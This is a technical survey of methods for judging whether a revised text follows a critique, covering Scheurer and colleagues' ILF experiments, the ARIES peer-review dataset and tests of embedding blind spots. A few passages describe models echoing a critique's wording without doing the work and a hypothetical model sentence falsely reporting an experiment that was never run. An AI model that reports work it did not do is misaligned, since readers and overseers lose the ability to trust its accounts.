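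The group then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected revisions and tested it on 100 new posts. One of the researchers preferred its summaries to human ones 51.0% of the time, with a standard error of 5.0 points. The rate was 44.0% for a model fine-tuned on the drafts and 35.0% for InstructGPT without fine-tuning. The human summaries, which Reddit users had written for their own posts, were a weak baseline. In 2023, people preferred paid annotators' summaries to summaries of this kind 72.0% of the time.

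The 51.0% result suggests that revisions are good training data, but it is weak evidence about the selection rule because the researchers did not fine-tune another model on randomly chosen revisions for comparison.

### The 2023 comparison

In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues repeated the work on a larger scale, paying annotators to write the critiques and judge the summaries. They chose 31 annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and collected critiques of drafts for 5,000 training posts, plus smaller sets for testing. Each critique had to name the draft's most important shortcoming as briefly as possible, but the annotators could phrase it however they liked. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, an InstructGPT model, wrote the drafts and five revisions of each.

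The researchers tested several selection rules on a development set of 200 posts. Human evaluators ranked the revisions, and a rule's win rate is how often its choice beat a randomly chosen revision.

One of the rules was a model judge called InstructRM. The researchers showed text-davinci-001 the post, the draft, the critique and a revision, and asked whether the revision incorporated the critique. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes", as a share of the probability it gives to either answer:

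R = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Small changes in wording can affect the answer, so a researcher new to the project wrote five versions of the question. The InstructRM ensemble averages the scores from all five.

The other rules do not use the critique. One picks the longest revision. Two others use a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which summaries people will like. The researchers used 5,000 comparisons to build one from GPT-3 and one from OPT, an open model from Meta.

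| Selection rule | Uses the critique | Win rate over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Longest revision | no | 65.0 ± 2.7% |
| Reward model (OPT) | no | 63.3 ± 2.7% |
| Reward model (GPT-3) | no | 61.8 ± 2.9% |
| InstructRM, best single question | yes | 58.0 ± 2.9% |
| InstructRM ensemble | yes | 56.0 ± 3.0% |
| InstructRM, worst single question | yes | 50.0 ± 3.0% |
| Embedding similarity to the critique | yes | 48.3 ± 3.0% |

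If the random choice comes from the same five revisions, it will match the rule's choice a fifth of the time, and each match counts as half a win. These win rates can then range only from 10%, for a rule that always picks the worst revision, to 90%, for a perfect rule. The ensemble's 56.0% corresponds to 57.5% when the two choices differ.

The result for similarity is less than one standard error from 50%. The 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 54%, so the filter could be slightly helpful or slightly harmful, but a large benefit is unlikely. The evidence that the judge beats similarity is also weaker than it appears in the table. The gap is 7.7 points, which is less than two standard errors if the two errors are independent (the standard error is then 4.2 points). The gap between similarity and choosing the longest revision is 16.7 points, or about four standard errors.

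The three most successful rules never used the critique. The win rate measures quality, so a revision that does exactly what the critique asked can still lose to a longer one that ignores it. For this reason, the table doesn't show which rule is best at finding revisions that incorporate the critique. Choosing revisions by word count would have worked well for a developer who only wanted better summaries.

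Choosing by length probably worked because most drafts had room for another fact or two. The drafts averaged 29 tokens (words or pieces of words), the limit was 48, and the annotators' own ideal summaries averaged 41. The researchers call this rule a task-specific heuristic, and it would presumably fail on tasks where the usual complaint is that a text is too long.

### Were the critiques too varied?

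Scheurer and colleagues believe similarity did worse in 2023 because the critiques were more diverse. In 2022 the researchers wrote the critiques themselves and often stated what the summary should include, whereas the 2023 critiques came from many annotators with few restrictions.

Annotators classed 77% of the critiques of the training drafts as about coverage, meaning that the summary left out something important. Another 16% were about accuracy, 5% about coherence and 2% about something else. A coverage critique usually asks for an addition, and similarity to the critique should work best for additions. If the 200 test posts had a similar mix, a filter that worked well on coverage should have done well overall.

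Let w be the win rate of the similarity rule on coverage critiques and v its win rate on the rest. Then:

0.77w + 0.23v = 48.3%

If w were 60%, v would have to be 9%, which is below the 10% a rule would get by always choosing the worst revision. Even if the true overall figure were 54%, the top of the confidence interval, v would be about 34%. Similarity could have clearly succeeded on coverage critiques only if it was badly misleading on accuracy and coherence. It more likely didn't help much with coverage critiques either.

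The relevant diversity may be in how the critiques are worded. "The summary leaves out important details" and "The summary should say that they have been together for seven months" are both coverage critiques, but only the second contains words that belong in the revision. The 2022 instructions favoured the second kind, and the 2023 instructions allowed both. When a draft had no shortcomings, the annotators could write something positive, which leaves a revision nothing to incorporate. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not report separate results for critiques that state the missing fact and critiques that only say something is missing.

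The critiques' short length may also have hurt the results. They averaged 20 tokens and dealt with one point, while a good summary has to cover the whole post. A revision that dwells on that point may be more similar to the critique than one that also covers the rest of the post. ROUGE-1 F1 favors the narrower revision by design, because every extra word that is not in the critique lowers precision. If the embedding score did the same, it would have penalized the longer summaries that people preferred.

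The two experiments also differed in the number of revisions the filter could choose from, which was 20 in 2022 and only five in 2023. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of five only 1.16. An equally accurate score would therefore produce about 60% of the earlier gain. The evaluators also changed, from the researchers themselves to independent annotators. And since the 2022 gain was so uncertain, the filter may never have worked well. Both experiments are compatible with a small true benefit.

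The group gives the same explanation for a second disappointing result. In 2022, a model fine-tuned on 100 revisions clearly beat InstructGPT. In 2023, a model fine-tuned on 100 revisions beat human summaries only 19.6% of the time, the same as a model fine-tuned on 100 drafts and less often than text-davinci-001 itself. With 5,000 revisions, the win rate was 31.3%, compared with 27.3% for training on drafts and 28.9% for training on human summaries. These win rates are far below the 51.0% from 2022 mainly because the human summaries were much better in 2023. The similarity rule can't be responsible, because the researchers had switched to the InstructRM ensemble to select the training data.

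All of this evidence comes from a single embedding network, tested on short summaries of Reddit posts. The group did not use BLEU, ROUGE, BM25 or BERTScore to compare revisions with the critique. Embedding networks have improved since 2022, but a better one would still measure similarity.

### How often revisions addressed the critique

The 2023 paper measured incorporation separately, by having crowd workers judge on another 500 posts whether each summary addressed the most important point of the critique. The table shows these results alongside both years' win rates against the drafts. The filter was embedding similarity in 2022 and the InstructRM ensemble in 2023.

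| Summary | Preferred to the draft, 2022 | Preferred to the draft, 2023 | Addressed the main point, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision chosen by the filter | 67.0% | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Revision chosen at random | 60.5% | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revision written without the critique | 50.3% | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Human summary | 60.8% | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Choosing revisions with the judge raised the rate of incorporation by 7.8 points over choosing at random, about 2.5 standard errors if the two errors are independent. This is better evidence for the judge than its win rate, because the judge was asked about incorporation. The workers did not assess revisions chosen by similarity, so there is no matching figure for the similarity rule, where one is most needed. In 2022, 72.0% of the revisions chosen by similarity incorporated at least one point of the critique, but those critiques made several points,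 so the standard was easier to meet.

A perfect filter could have done better than 57.4%. If each revision had an independent 49.6% chance of addressing the main point, at least one of five would do so 97% of the time. But some critiques are harder to act on than others, so revisions of the same draft tend to succeed or fail together, and a perfect filter would score below 97%. Nobody has measured how far below, so it's hard to say whether the judge missed many good revisions or had few to find.

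The 30.8% matters most for deciding what "followed" means, because it is the share of revisions that fixed the main fault although the model had not seen the critique. In 2022, when the model often just copied the draft, the share was 15%. By 2023 its revisions without the critique were also better than the drafts, so it was evidently making real changes, some of which happened to be the ones the critic wanted.

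The critique therefore accounts for a net rise of 18.8 points, from 30.8% to 49.6%. If seeing the critique never stopped the model from making a fix it would have made anyway, about three fifths of the successful revisions in the random-choice group would have succeeded without it. A judge that answers "Yes" for all the successful revisions is right that they address the critique, but that doesn't mean the critique caused them all.

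The human summaries seem to be even stronger evidence for this. Scheurer and colleagues note that 74.0% of them addressed the critique, although their writers had not explicitly received it. But the same worker wrote both the critique and the ideal summary for each post, so the writers knew what they thought was wrong with the draft. Surprisingly, other workers judged that a quarter of the summaries did not address their own writer's main complaint. Disagreement between annotators may explain some of this, since two annotators comparing the same pair of summaries agreed only 70% of the time.

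Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, used a sharper control in a version of ILF for computer programs. They gave a model a faulty program and a critique of either that program or a different one. With the right critique, the model produced at least one working program in ten attempts for 13.8% of the tasks, compared with 4.0% with the wrong critique. The model was asked to revise in both cases, so the difference must come from the critique's content.

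Their filter for programs kept only revisions that passed automatic tests. As the researchers point out, a program can pass these tests without using the critique, for example by solving the problem in a completely different way. The filter still produced useful training data, because for this purpose it was enough that the programs worked. A model fine-tuned on just 78 of the surviving revisions solved 36% of new tasks on the first attempt, compared with 22% for a model fine-tuned on the dataset's own solutions.

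Swapping critiques would also be an easy way to test a similarity score. If a revision is as similar to critiques of other drafts of the same post as it is to the critique of its own draft, the score is measuring the topic they share.

### Evidence since 2023

No one appears to have independently repeated the 2023 comparison. Chen and colleagues reprint its results for similarity, length and InstructRM in a peer-reviewed journal, but the data are the same.

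The closest thing to new evidence comes from people revising their own writing. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, asked 893 Americans to write notes adding context to political posts, in the style of X's Community Notes. GPT-4 then commented on each note, either arguing against it, supporting it, or neutrally restating it, and the participants revised their notes. Another 1,354 people rated the notes for helpfulness. The researchers used the cosine similarity between the comment and the revised note to measure how far the writer had accepted the feedback.

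Higher similarity was associated with more improvement. In the study's statistical model, a 0.1 rise in similarity multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 1.43 according to Democratic raters and by 1.28 according to Republican raters. This result favours similarity more than the 2023 result did. However, it compares notes by different people, and a conscientious participant may both use the feedback more and write better. A best-of-N filter chooses among revisions of one draft, so differences between writers can't help it.

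The same data also show why "acceptance" is a doubtful name for the score. Similarity was highest for neutral comments, which only rephrased the participant's note and gave the participant nothing to accept. Someone who received a neutral comment and changed nothing would have scored well. Similarity was 0.052 lower for supportive comments and 0.094 lower for opposing ones. It predicted improvement more strongly for these two types, which contained new material that a writer could add.

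Other researchers have used similarity to count accepted suggestions but have not tested it as a way to choose revisions. *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), a study of school pupils' essays, avoids the problem with unchanged text by first finding the sentences a pupil changed, then matching suggestions to them by meaning. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) instead uses a newer model judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to decide whether scientific reviewers took up each piece of advice.

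## Matching a critique to the edits made in response

Scientific peer review supplies many real critiques along with the revisions that followed them. A revised paper contains many edits, and usually only a few of them answer any one critique. If similarity were a good sign that an edit answers a critique, a program could find those few by picking the edits most similar to the critique. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset that tests this. Picking edits by similarity score did much better than chance, but most of the edits picked did not answer the critique.

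### From reviews to labelled edits

The researchers collected 6,501 computer science papers from OpenReview, a website where conferences post papers, reviews and authors' replies. The draft is the last version before the first review, and the revision is the latest version available. A program paired each paragraph of the revision with the draft paragraph that shared the most two-word sequences with it, preferring paragraphs in about the same place. Every changed, new or deleted paragraph counted as one edit.

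Two annotators read 42 reviews and marked each passage that stated or implied a request the authors could meet by editing the paper. They left out praise, summaries and complaints too vague to act on, such as "Lacks novelty". This produced 196 critiques. For each one, an expert compared the two versions, read the authors' replies and decided which edits answered the critique. A second annotator labelled 25 of the critiques, and the two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.8. (Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.)

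The authors addressed 78% of the critiques. For 28% of all critiques they only replied to the reviewer, and for another 7% the change did not show up in the extracted text, for instance because they had redrawn a figure. That leaves 43%, or 85 critiques, with matching edits, an average of 2.1 each. The other critiques stayed in the test, and the right answer for them is to pick no edit.

Labelling a review by hand takes about 30 minutes, so the researchers built a training set of 3,892 critiques automatically. Authors often quote a critique in their reply and then describe the change in almost the same words they added to the paper. A program looked for these quotations and linked each critique to any edit whose two-word runs overlapped with the reply by at least 25%. Of 50 links the researchers checked, 46 were correct, but the rule found only 2% of the links the expert had made by hand.

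Word overlap can therefore be a reliable sign if the threshold is high and the comparison is with the authors' description of the edit. A training filter with plenty of revisions to choose from could still be useful if it missed most of the good ones. But a critique is less helpful for this comparison than the authors' reply, because the critic has not seen the edit.

### How well each method found the edits

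In the table, *precision* is the share of the edits the method picked that answer the critique, and *recall* is the share of all edits that answer the critique that the method picked. The researchers pooled the pairs from all critiques before calculating these figures, so the F1 is a *micro-F1*. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
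| Random choice | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| SPECTER2 embeddings, untrained on the task | 8.1 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 to 14.7 |
| BM25 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 6.7 to 17.1 |
| SPECTER2 embeddings, fine-tuned | 17.0 | 29.3 | 21.5 | 16.0 to 27.4 |
| GPT-4 | 24.2 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 18.2 to 39.4 |
| Human expert | 65.6 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 54.9 to 81.0 |

BM25 scored each critique against the whole revised paragraph. SPECTER2, an embedding network for scientific papers, scored each pair by the similarity between the critique's vector and the edit's. GPT-4 received a paper's critiques and edits together, with added and deleted words in brackets, and listed the matches. Neither the human expert nor the models had the authors' replies.

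Only 1.7% of the possible critique-edit pairs are true matches. BM25's precision is about seven times that, so shared words help, but about seven of every eight edits it picked were wrong.

Fine-tuning doubled SPECTER2's F1. Each training example consisted of a critique c, a matching edit x₊ and an edit x₋ from a different paper, and training adjusted the network to reduce:

loss = max(0, sim(c, x₋) − sim(c, x₊) + 0.5)

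The loss is zero when the matching edit's similarity to the critique exceeds the non-matching edit's by at least 0.5. Training with this loss shifts the score from measuring similar content towards measuring whether an edit answers the critique. However, because the non-matching edits came from other papers, the network could often reduce the loss just by recognising the topic, so training put little pressure on it to distinguish two edits on the same topic.

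Even when the researchers kept only edits that add a whole paragraph, BM25's F1 rose to just 13.3%, while GPT-4, judging one pair at a time, reached 42.1%. So BM25's inability to tell new words from words already in the draft doesn't seem to be its main problem. Requests for removals aren't the main problem either, since they made up only 8% of the critiques. Most critiques asked for an explanation, a comparison or a further result, and 71% of the edits that answered a critique only added text.

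Similarity scores work well for additions when the critique supplies the missing fact, as in the earlier example about the length of a trial. Reviewers usually can't supply it. For example, a reviewer who asks for a comparison with another method doesn't know the result, so the critique lacks the edit's most important words. On average, the overlap in single words between a critique and an edit that answered it was only 6.6%.

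D'Arcy and colleagues also had GPT-4 write an edit for each critique to supply the missing words. They then used the generated edit as a reference, with BM25 finding the real edits most similar to it. F1 was 8.3% with the generated edit and 11.3% with the critique itself. On added paragraphs, the scores were 14.7% and 13.3%. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so there is no sign that the generated edit helped.

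A shared topic helps to rule out wrong edits in ARIES, because many of them have nothing to do with the critique. It can't separate the revisions that a critique filter compares, because they are all attempts to answer the same critique. But several of those revisions may be good, and a best-of-N filter needs to find only one.

### Newer models on similar tasks

These models date from 2023 or earlier. In *Metag*, Sundar, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a similar task, using 349 requests from reviews of papers that ICLR, a machine learning conference, accepted in 2024. Each request had about 930 candidate edits on average, some only a few words long, and about seven of the 930 were correct. On the 60 test requests, F1 was 9.8% for BM25, 6.9% for a classifier trained on embeddings, and 36.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026.

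BM25 did no better than in ARIES, although its query now included the authors' reply as well as the critique. Sundar and colleagues explain that requests often describe the purpose of a change without using the words it introduced. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is low too, but people also found the task hard. Two annotators labelled each request, and their choices overlapped by about 50%, calculated in the same way as F1. This is only a rough guide to how well a person would score, because the final labels include only the edits both annotators picked.

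In *Author-in-the-Loop Response Generation and Evaluation*, Ruan and Gurevych (2026) report a much higher F1 of 83.4% for a fine-tuned language model that decides whether a critique and an edit match. Most of the difference may come from the test data, since about a fifth of their pairs were true matches, compared with 1.7% in ARIES. A classifier that accepts 83% of the true matches and 4% of the other pairs would have a precision of 84% if a fifth of the pairs match, but only 26% if 1.7% do.

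In *AutoSupervision*, Li, Jung and colleagues (2026) used papers and reviews from the journal *Nature Communications*. They gave models the critiques, the authors' replies and the revised paper, and asked them to find the passages that address each critique. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached an F1 of 71.9%, and GPT-5.5 reached 70.2%. These figures are not comparable with the others, because the models look for passages instead of edits, they never see the draft, and GPT-5.5 produced the labels. Finding the right passage was easier than deciding whether it resolved the critique, a task on which the best model got a combined score of only 0.501 out of 1.

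GPT-5.5 scored 0.236 on the second task with only the critique and the authors' reply, 0.394 with the critique and the revised paper, and 0.455 with all three. The reply is weak evidence on its own because authors do not always do what they promise. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used language models to check about 89,000 promises authors made to reviewers at two conferences, and found about a quarter missing from the final papers. The true share is uncertain because such checks were only 74% to 78% accurate on a sample. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) examined 25 review histories and found that authors partly conceded ethical criticisms in their replies but left the concessions out of later submissions.

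### Errors in both directions

One of the ARIES researchers examined 50 edits that GPT-4 had wrongly matched to a critique. In 40% of them, the edit shared a topic or some words with the critique but did not address it. Often the shared words were not part of the change. In 28%, GPT-4 ignored what the authors had added or deleted. For example, if a reviewer asks for experiments on CIFAR10, a collection of images, and the paper already has one, GPT-4 may pick an edit to the paragraph that mentions it.

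Another 28% of the errors came from the way GPT-4 listed its answers. After listing two correct edits in a row, it sometimes went on to list the next few edit numbers as well. Faulty text extraction caused 12%, and some errors fall into more than one group.

Similarity scores cannot avoid the errors from shared topics because they measure only how similar two texts are. Ruan and Gurevych had this problem when they combined similarity rules with trained classifiers to link critiques and replies to edits. In a manual check, 86% of the linked edits were relevant for papers from one source and 71% for papers from another. The errors came mainly from similar texts that did not address the critique. Comparing the critique with only the added and deleted words would prevent some of the errors that come from ignoring the change, but a model that can read the markup may still ignore the change.

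GPT-4 also missed true matches, often where the critique and the edit had few words in common. For example, a reviewer may ask for implementation details, and the authors may add a link to their code. A reader needs some knowledge of what the code would contain to see that the link answers the request.

Many critiques do not state a request at all. D'Arcy and colleagues call a critique *direct* if it makes clear what the authors should do, even if it is worded as a complaint, such as regret that they ran no experiments on a particular dataset. An *indirect* critique only makes an observation, such as "Only one dataset was used", and leaves the authors to work out that they should add another. GPT-4's F1 was 40.4% on direct critiques and 28.2% on indirect ones. The human expert's also fell, from 78.6% to 61.3%. (These figures are higher than those in the table because they leave out critiques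 with no matching edit.)

The researchers did not split BM25's results in this way, but indirect critiques should be especially hard for it. The observation about one dataset doesn't include the new dataset's name or any word for adding something. A revision that repeated the observation as a limitation would share more words with the critique than a revision that reported a second experiment.

### How GPT-4's edits differed from the authors'

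D'Arcy and colleagues also had GPT-4 write its own edits for the 85 critiques that the authors had answered in the text. It could use placeholders for results it did not have. Two of the researchers compared GPT-4's edits with the authors' edits, knowing which were which.

| The edit... | GPT-4 | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| reuses the critique's wording | 48% | 4% |
| fully complies with the critique | 94% | 68% |
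| promises to deal with the point later or elsewhere | 21% | 6% |
| contains technical details | 38% | 53% |

In one case, a reviewer asked for tests with "more natural perturbations", such as noisy or blurred inputs. GPT-4's edit repeats this phrase and both examples. An edit that borrows the critique's wording can still be good. The judges found GPT-4's edits more thorough than the authors' in 25% of cases, less thorough in 29% and equally thorough in the rest. GPT-4 did better on critiques that needed no new data and worse on those that did.

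A similarity filter would give high scores to edits that repeat the critique's words, whether or not they did anything useful. Another reviewer asked how a method would work for node classification, which means sorting the points of a network into categories. GPT-4 wrote that performance on node classification was beyond the paper's scope and left it for future work. This edit shares the critique's key words but supplies no result. An edit that reported the result as a few numbers might well score lower.

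Given the gap between 48% and 4%, a threshold based on people's revisions, which rarely repeat the critique, would probably be too lenient for revisions by a model like GPT-4. Newer models may borrow less from the critique, so developers would need to check the threshold for each model.

### Justified refusals

Sometimes the right response to a critique is to reject it. One reviewer thought the authors had used too much of their data for training and asked, "Can't we use, e.g., 5% of all nodes for training?" The authors kept their method and added that "our split of 80%-10%-10% is a standard split".

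Suppose a model had instead written "We use 5% of all nodes for training". All eight words occur in the ten-word question, so the sentence's ROUGE-1 F1 is 16/18 = 0.89. The authors' sentence also has eight words, if the percentages count as one, but shares only "of" with the question, so it scores 2/18 = 0.11. A best-of-N filter would rank the model's sentence far higher, although that sentence would be false unless somebody had rerun the experiment.

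About a third of the authors' edits did not do exactly what the reviewer had asked. Some met the purpose of the critique in a different way, and in others the authors argued that the critique was mistaken or could not be met. GPT-4 almost never argued against a critique. The true difference in how often they disagree is probably larger, because authors who disagree often leave the paper unchanged and explain themselves to the reviewer. In that case the best revision may be no change. D'Arcy and colleagues did not judge how often the authors were right to refuse.

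Authors can also have good reasons for dropping a change they had agreed to. Chen and Gurevych mention inconclusive experiments and tight deadlines. Some newer datasets record how authors respond to a critique in more detail. Ruan and Gurevych label replies that reject a criticism or a request, and *RbtAct* (2026) distinguishes completed revisions from specific plans and vague promises.

Writers may have more reason to reject a critique when it comes from a model. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which students who did not know the source of their feedback rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments, but less than 20% of their instructors'. A filter that keeps only revisions that follow the critique would discard these refusals, even if it identified such revisions perfectly. Developers who want good texts would have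 to judge separately whether each critique is worth following.

### Feedback on student essays

Education researchers have found more direct ways to measure whether a revision followed the feedback. One is to measure the feature the feedback asked for. In *eRevise+RF* (2025), a study of an automatic system that comments on student essays, annotators counted the pieces of evidence in each draft. When the feedback asked for more evidence, the count rose by 128% in the next draft. This measure doesn't depend on whether students used the feedback's wording, but they might have added some of the evidence without the feedback.

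The measure of a revision has to fit what the critique requested. Among essays at another feedback level, the evidence count fell by 11.3% after a later round of feedback, perhaps because the students were making their evidence more specific. Counting evidence alone would make such a revision look like a failure.

Other studies count suggestions. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), in which trainee teachers revised learning goals, divides the number of suggestions they carried out by the number of errors the feedback identified. *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* divides the number of suggestions pupils adopted by the number they received, across 28,977 pairs of a pupil and a writing task. It also uses a similarity threshold of 0.75 to separate AI suggestions that the teacher kept from those the teacher rewrote. Similarity is better suited to this use because it compares two versions of the same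 suggestion.

Better essays are weaker evidence that students followed the comments. In a randomised trial with 354 economics students, Lu and colleagues found that revisions were better when teaching assistants had AI suggestions available while writing feedback. The improvement was half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But the grades measured only the quality of the revisions, so they don't show whether students used the feedback.

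## Changes in meaning and surface features that mislead the scores

Real critiques and revisions differ in many ways at once, so a wrong match seldom shows what caused the error. Researchers can find out by changing a text in one known way and checking whether the score changes as it should.

### How controlled tests work

In the simplest version of the test, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, scored good human-written texts, damaged them, and scored them again. The damage included cutting off the end of a text or negating some of its sentences. A metric fails the test if the damaged texts score as high on average as the originals. Scores should also fall further as the damage grows, so a text that has lost 20% of its words should score below one that has lost 10%.

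A harder version adds a competitor. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, used a program that turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph by a fixed rule and turns it back into a sentence. The result, called a *foil*, keeps most of the original words but means something else. Two people who checked 200 foils agreed that nearly all had a different meaning. If s is the original sentence, p a correct paraphrase and f the foil, then:

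triplet accuracy = share of triplets in which sim(s, p) > sim(s, f)

A random score gets 50%. A training filter makes a similar choice when one revision makes the requested change in new words and another repeats the critique's words but gets the content wrong.

BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, although learned metrics agree better with human ratings, so passing these tests doesn't make a score good. The tests also compare a text with a reference, a paraphrase or a question, never with a critique, so any conclusion about critiques has to be inferred.

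### Negation

Neural networks learn a word's vector from the words around it. "The trial was blinded" and "The trial was not blinded" occur in much the same contexts, as do "safe" and "unsafe", so the vectors in each pair end up close together. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason embeddings are insensitive to negation.

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, give an example in which BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, assigns 0.67 to a sentence that rewords the reference and negates it. Across the 29 embedding models that Li and colleagues tested, the negated sentence scored at least as high as the correct paraphrase in 29% of cases, and in 31% when an antonym replaced "not".

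Further training can reduce the problem. Anschütz and colleagues collected about 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases, and used most of them to further train the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2. The table shows how much deliberate errors in translations changed the model's score before and after this training. Each figure is a percentage of the change caused by an unrelated translation.

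| Error in the translation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 14% | 63% |
| Antonym | 7% | 23% |
| Name replaced | 12% | 4% |
| Noun removed | 4% | 4% |
| Number replaced | 1% | 2% |

The training worked as intended, but the model's sensitivity to wrong names fell by two thirds. Its average on 20 search benchmarks also dropped, from 43.1 to 36.1. Developers who fix one weakness in an embedding model therefore need to retest for the others.

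When a critique negates a claim in the draft, scoring similarity to the critique usually favours the unchanged draft. Suppose the draft is "The trial was blinded" and the critique is "The trial was not blinded". All four of the draft's words appear in the critique, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 8/9 = 0.89. The revision "The trial was open-label" is correct, because an open-label trial is not blinded, but it shares only three words with the critique and scores 6/9 = 0.67.

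### Swapped roles and names

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the sentence is "The snake bites the tiger", the paraphrase is "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and the foil is "The tiger bites the snake". The foil has exactly the same words as the original, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 1, while the paraphrase shares only "tiger" and scores 2/13, or about 0.15. Averaging simple word vectors also gives the original and the foil identical results, because word order doesn't affect the average. Newer networks adjust each word's vector to its context, which helps, but the foil still scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 21% of cases.

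Wrong names have become much easier to detect. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested two large embedding models, one from the Qwen3 family and one built on Gemma 3. Both were almost perfect at separating a paraphrase from a sentence about a different person or thing. They did much worse when the altered sentence kept the same objects but changed a colour, a size or the relation between two objects.

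Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, extended the foil test to more than 275 languages. They checked whether the translation of an English sentence was closer to that sentence than to its foil. The models handled negation best on all three datasets. Swapped roles, antonyms and more general words ("bird" for "penguin") were harder, and no model was right every time.

This suggests that negation errors have become less common, but the two results aren't directly comparable. In the 2025 test, the foil competed with a paraphrase in different words, whereas in ALEE it competed with the original English sentence. Larger models also weren't always more accurate. LaBSE, a small model trained to match translations, averaged 0.879, while the largest Qwen3 embedding model averaged 0.801. The multilingual task suits LaBSE, so the ranking might differ for critiques and revisions in English.

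A critique might read "The company sued the union, not the other way round". The corrected revision and the uncorrected draft could use the same words in a different order, so ROUGE-1 and BM25 would give them equal scores.

### Changed numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number, and tested 13 embedding models on them. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and its answers give an investor with 20% and an investor with 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models reached 56%, and older types 51%.

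Accuracy depended on the format of the number, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.8 but only 50% for four-digit integers, which include years.

These questions require the model to compare quantities, which is harder than recognising a number that the critique states. The translation errors in the table above are closer to that easier task, yet the embedding score hardly changed when a number was wrong. A number is only a small part of the sentence, and changing it barely alters the overall meaning that the network represents.

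Lexical scores match numbers exactly, but a critique often contains both the wrong number and the right one. For example, the draft "The trial began in 2015" and the revision "The trial began in 2016" each share all five of their words with the critique "The trial began in 2016, not 2015", so both score 10/12 = 0.83. BM25 also ties if the two years are equally rare in the collection. An embedding score will usually differ a little between the draft and the revision, but it can reliably favour the right year only if the network has captured that "not" rules out 2015.

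### Deletions

Cutting part of a text often fails to lower its score, though it should. When He and colleagues cut words from the end of news summaries, several popular scores, including BERTScore F1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, did not fall steadily. BERTScore's precision rose as its recall fell, and the two changes cancelled out in F1. The researchers suspect that different summaries of the same article are more alike at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words least likely to match.

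All the scores passed the same test on single-sentence translations, where the good text differed from the reference by only a few words. The failure therefore depends on how closely the text resembles the reference. A critique usually resembles a revision much less than two summaries of one article resemble each other, so precision can be an even greater problem when the critique is the reference.

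Deleting content can raise a revision's score, as with the earlier request to say that a trial lasted six weeks. The revision "The drug reduced symptoms in a trial that lasted six weeks" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67 with the critique. Deleting the drug's effect, which leaves "The trial lasted six weeks", raises the score to 10/12 = 0.83. The shorter revision complies with the critique but omits the main finding, and a best-of-N filter would select it.

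He et al. recommend giving recall more weight than precision. This would help detect deletions, but it would also raise the scores of padded text. BERTScore's recall variant failed another of their tests, in which the damaged text was a copy of the source.

### Correct text in different words

A good text can also score lower than a worse one because its wording differs from the reference. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) used German sentences with three English versions each: a machine translation with errors, a corrected version of that translation, and an independent human translation.

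With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore ranked the corrected version above the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every kind of error. Hanna and Bojar then made the corrected version the reference and compared the independent translation with the faulty one. For most kinds of error, BERTScore ranked the independent translation higher only 44% to 50% of the time, because the faulty one shared enough wording with the reference to offset its errors. BLEU ranked the independent translation higher less than 13% of the time.

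A critique often creates the same difficulty, because the critic wrote it while looking at the draft and may quote from it. Revisions that stay close to the draft then have an advantage over those that solve the problem in new words. Hanna and Bojar concluded that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than to choosing among several candidates from one system, as a best-of-N filter does.

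Li and colleagues' results show the same effect. They used two collections of paraphrases. Pairs in the first shared most of their words, while pairs in the second, which was written by ChatGPT, shared far fewer. LaBSE ranked highest of the 29 models on the first collection, with a combined score of 0.97, but scored only 0.54 on the second. The best model on the second collection, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.80.

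### Telling the embedding model what to look for

Many current embedding models accept an instruction with the query, such as "Retrieve text based on user query". A developer could use the instruction to ask for the revision that carries out the critique instead of the one that most resembles it.

The evidence so far on giving embedding models instructions is discouraging. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested 47 instructions on eight embedding models, using the task of finding answers to science questions. Suitable instructions worked better overall, but unsuitable ones regularly did about as well. For one of the strongest models, a string of random keystrokes was among the best instructions.

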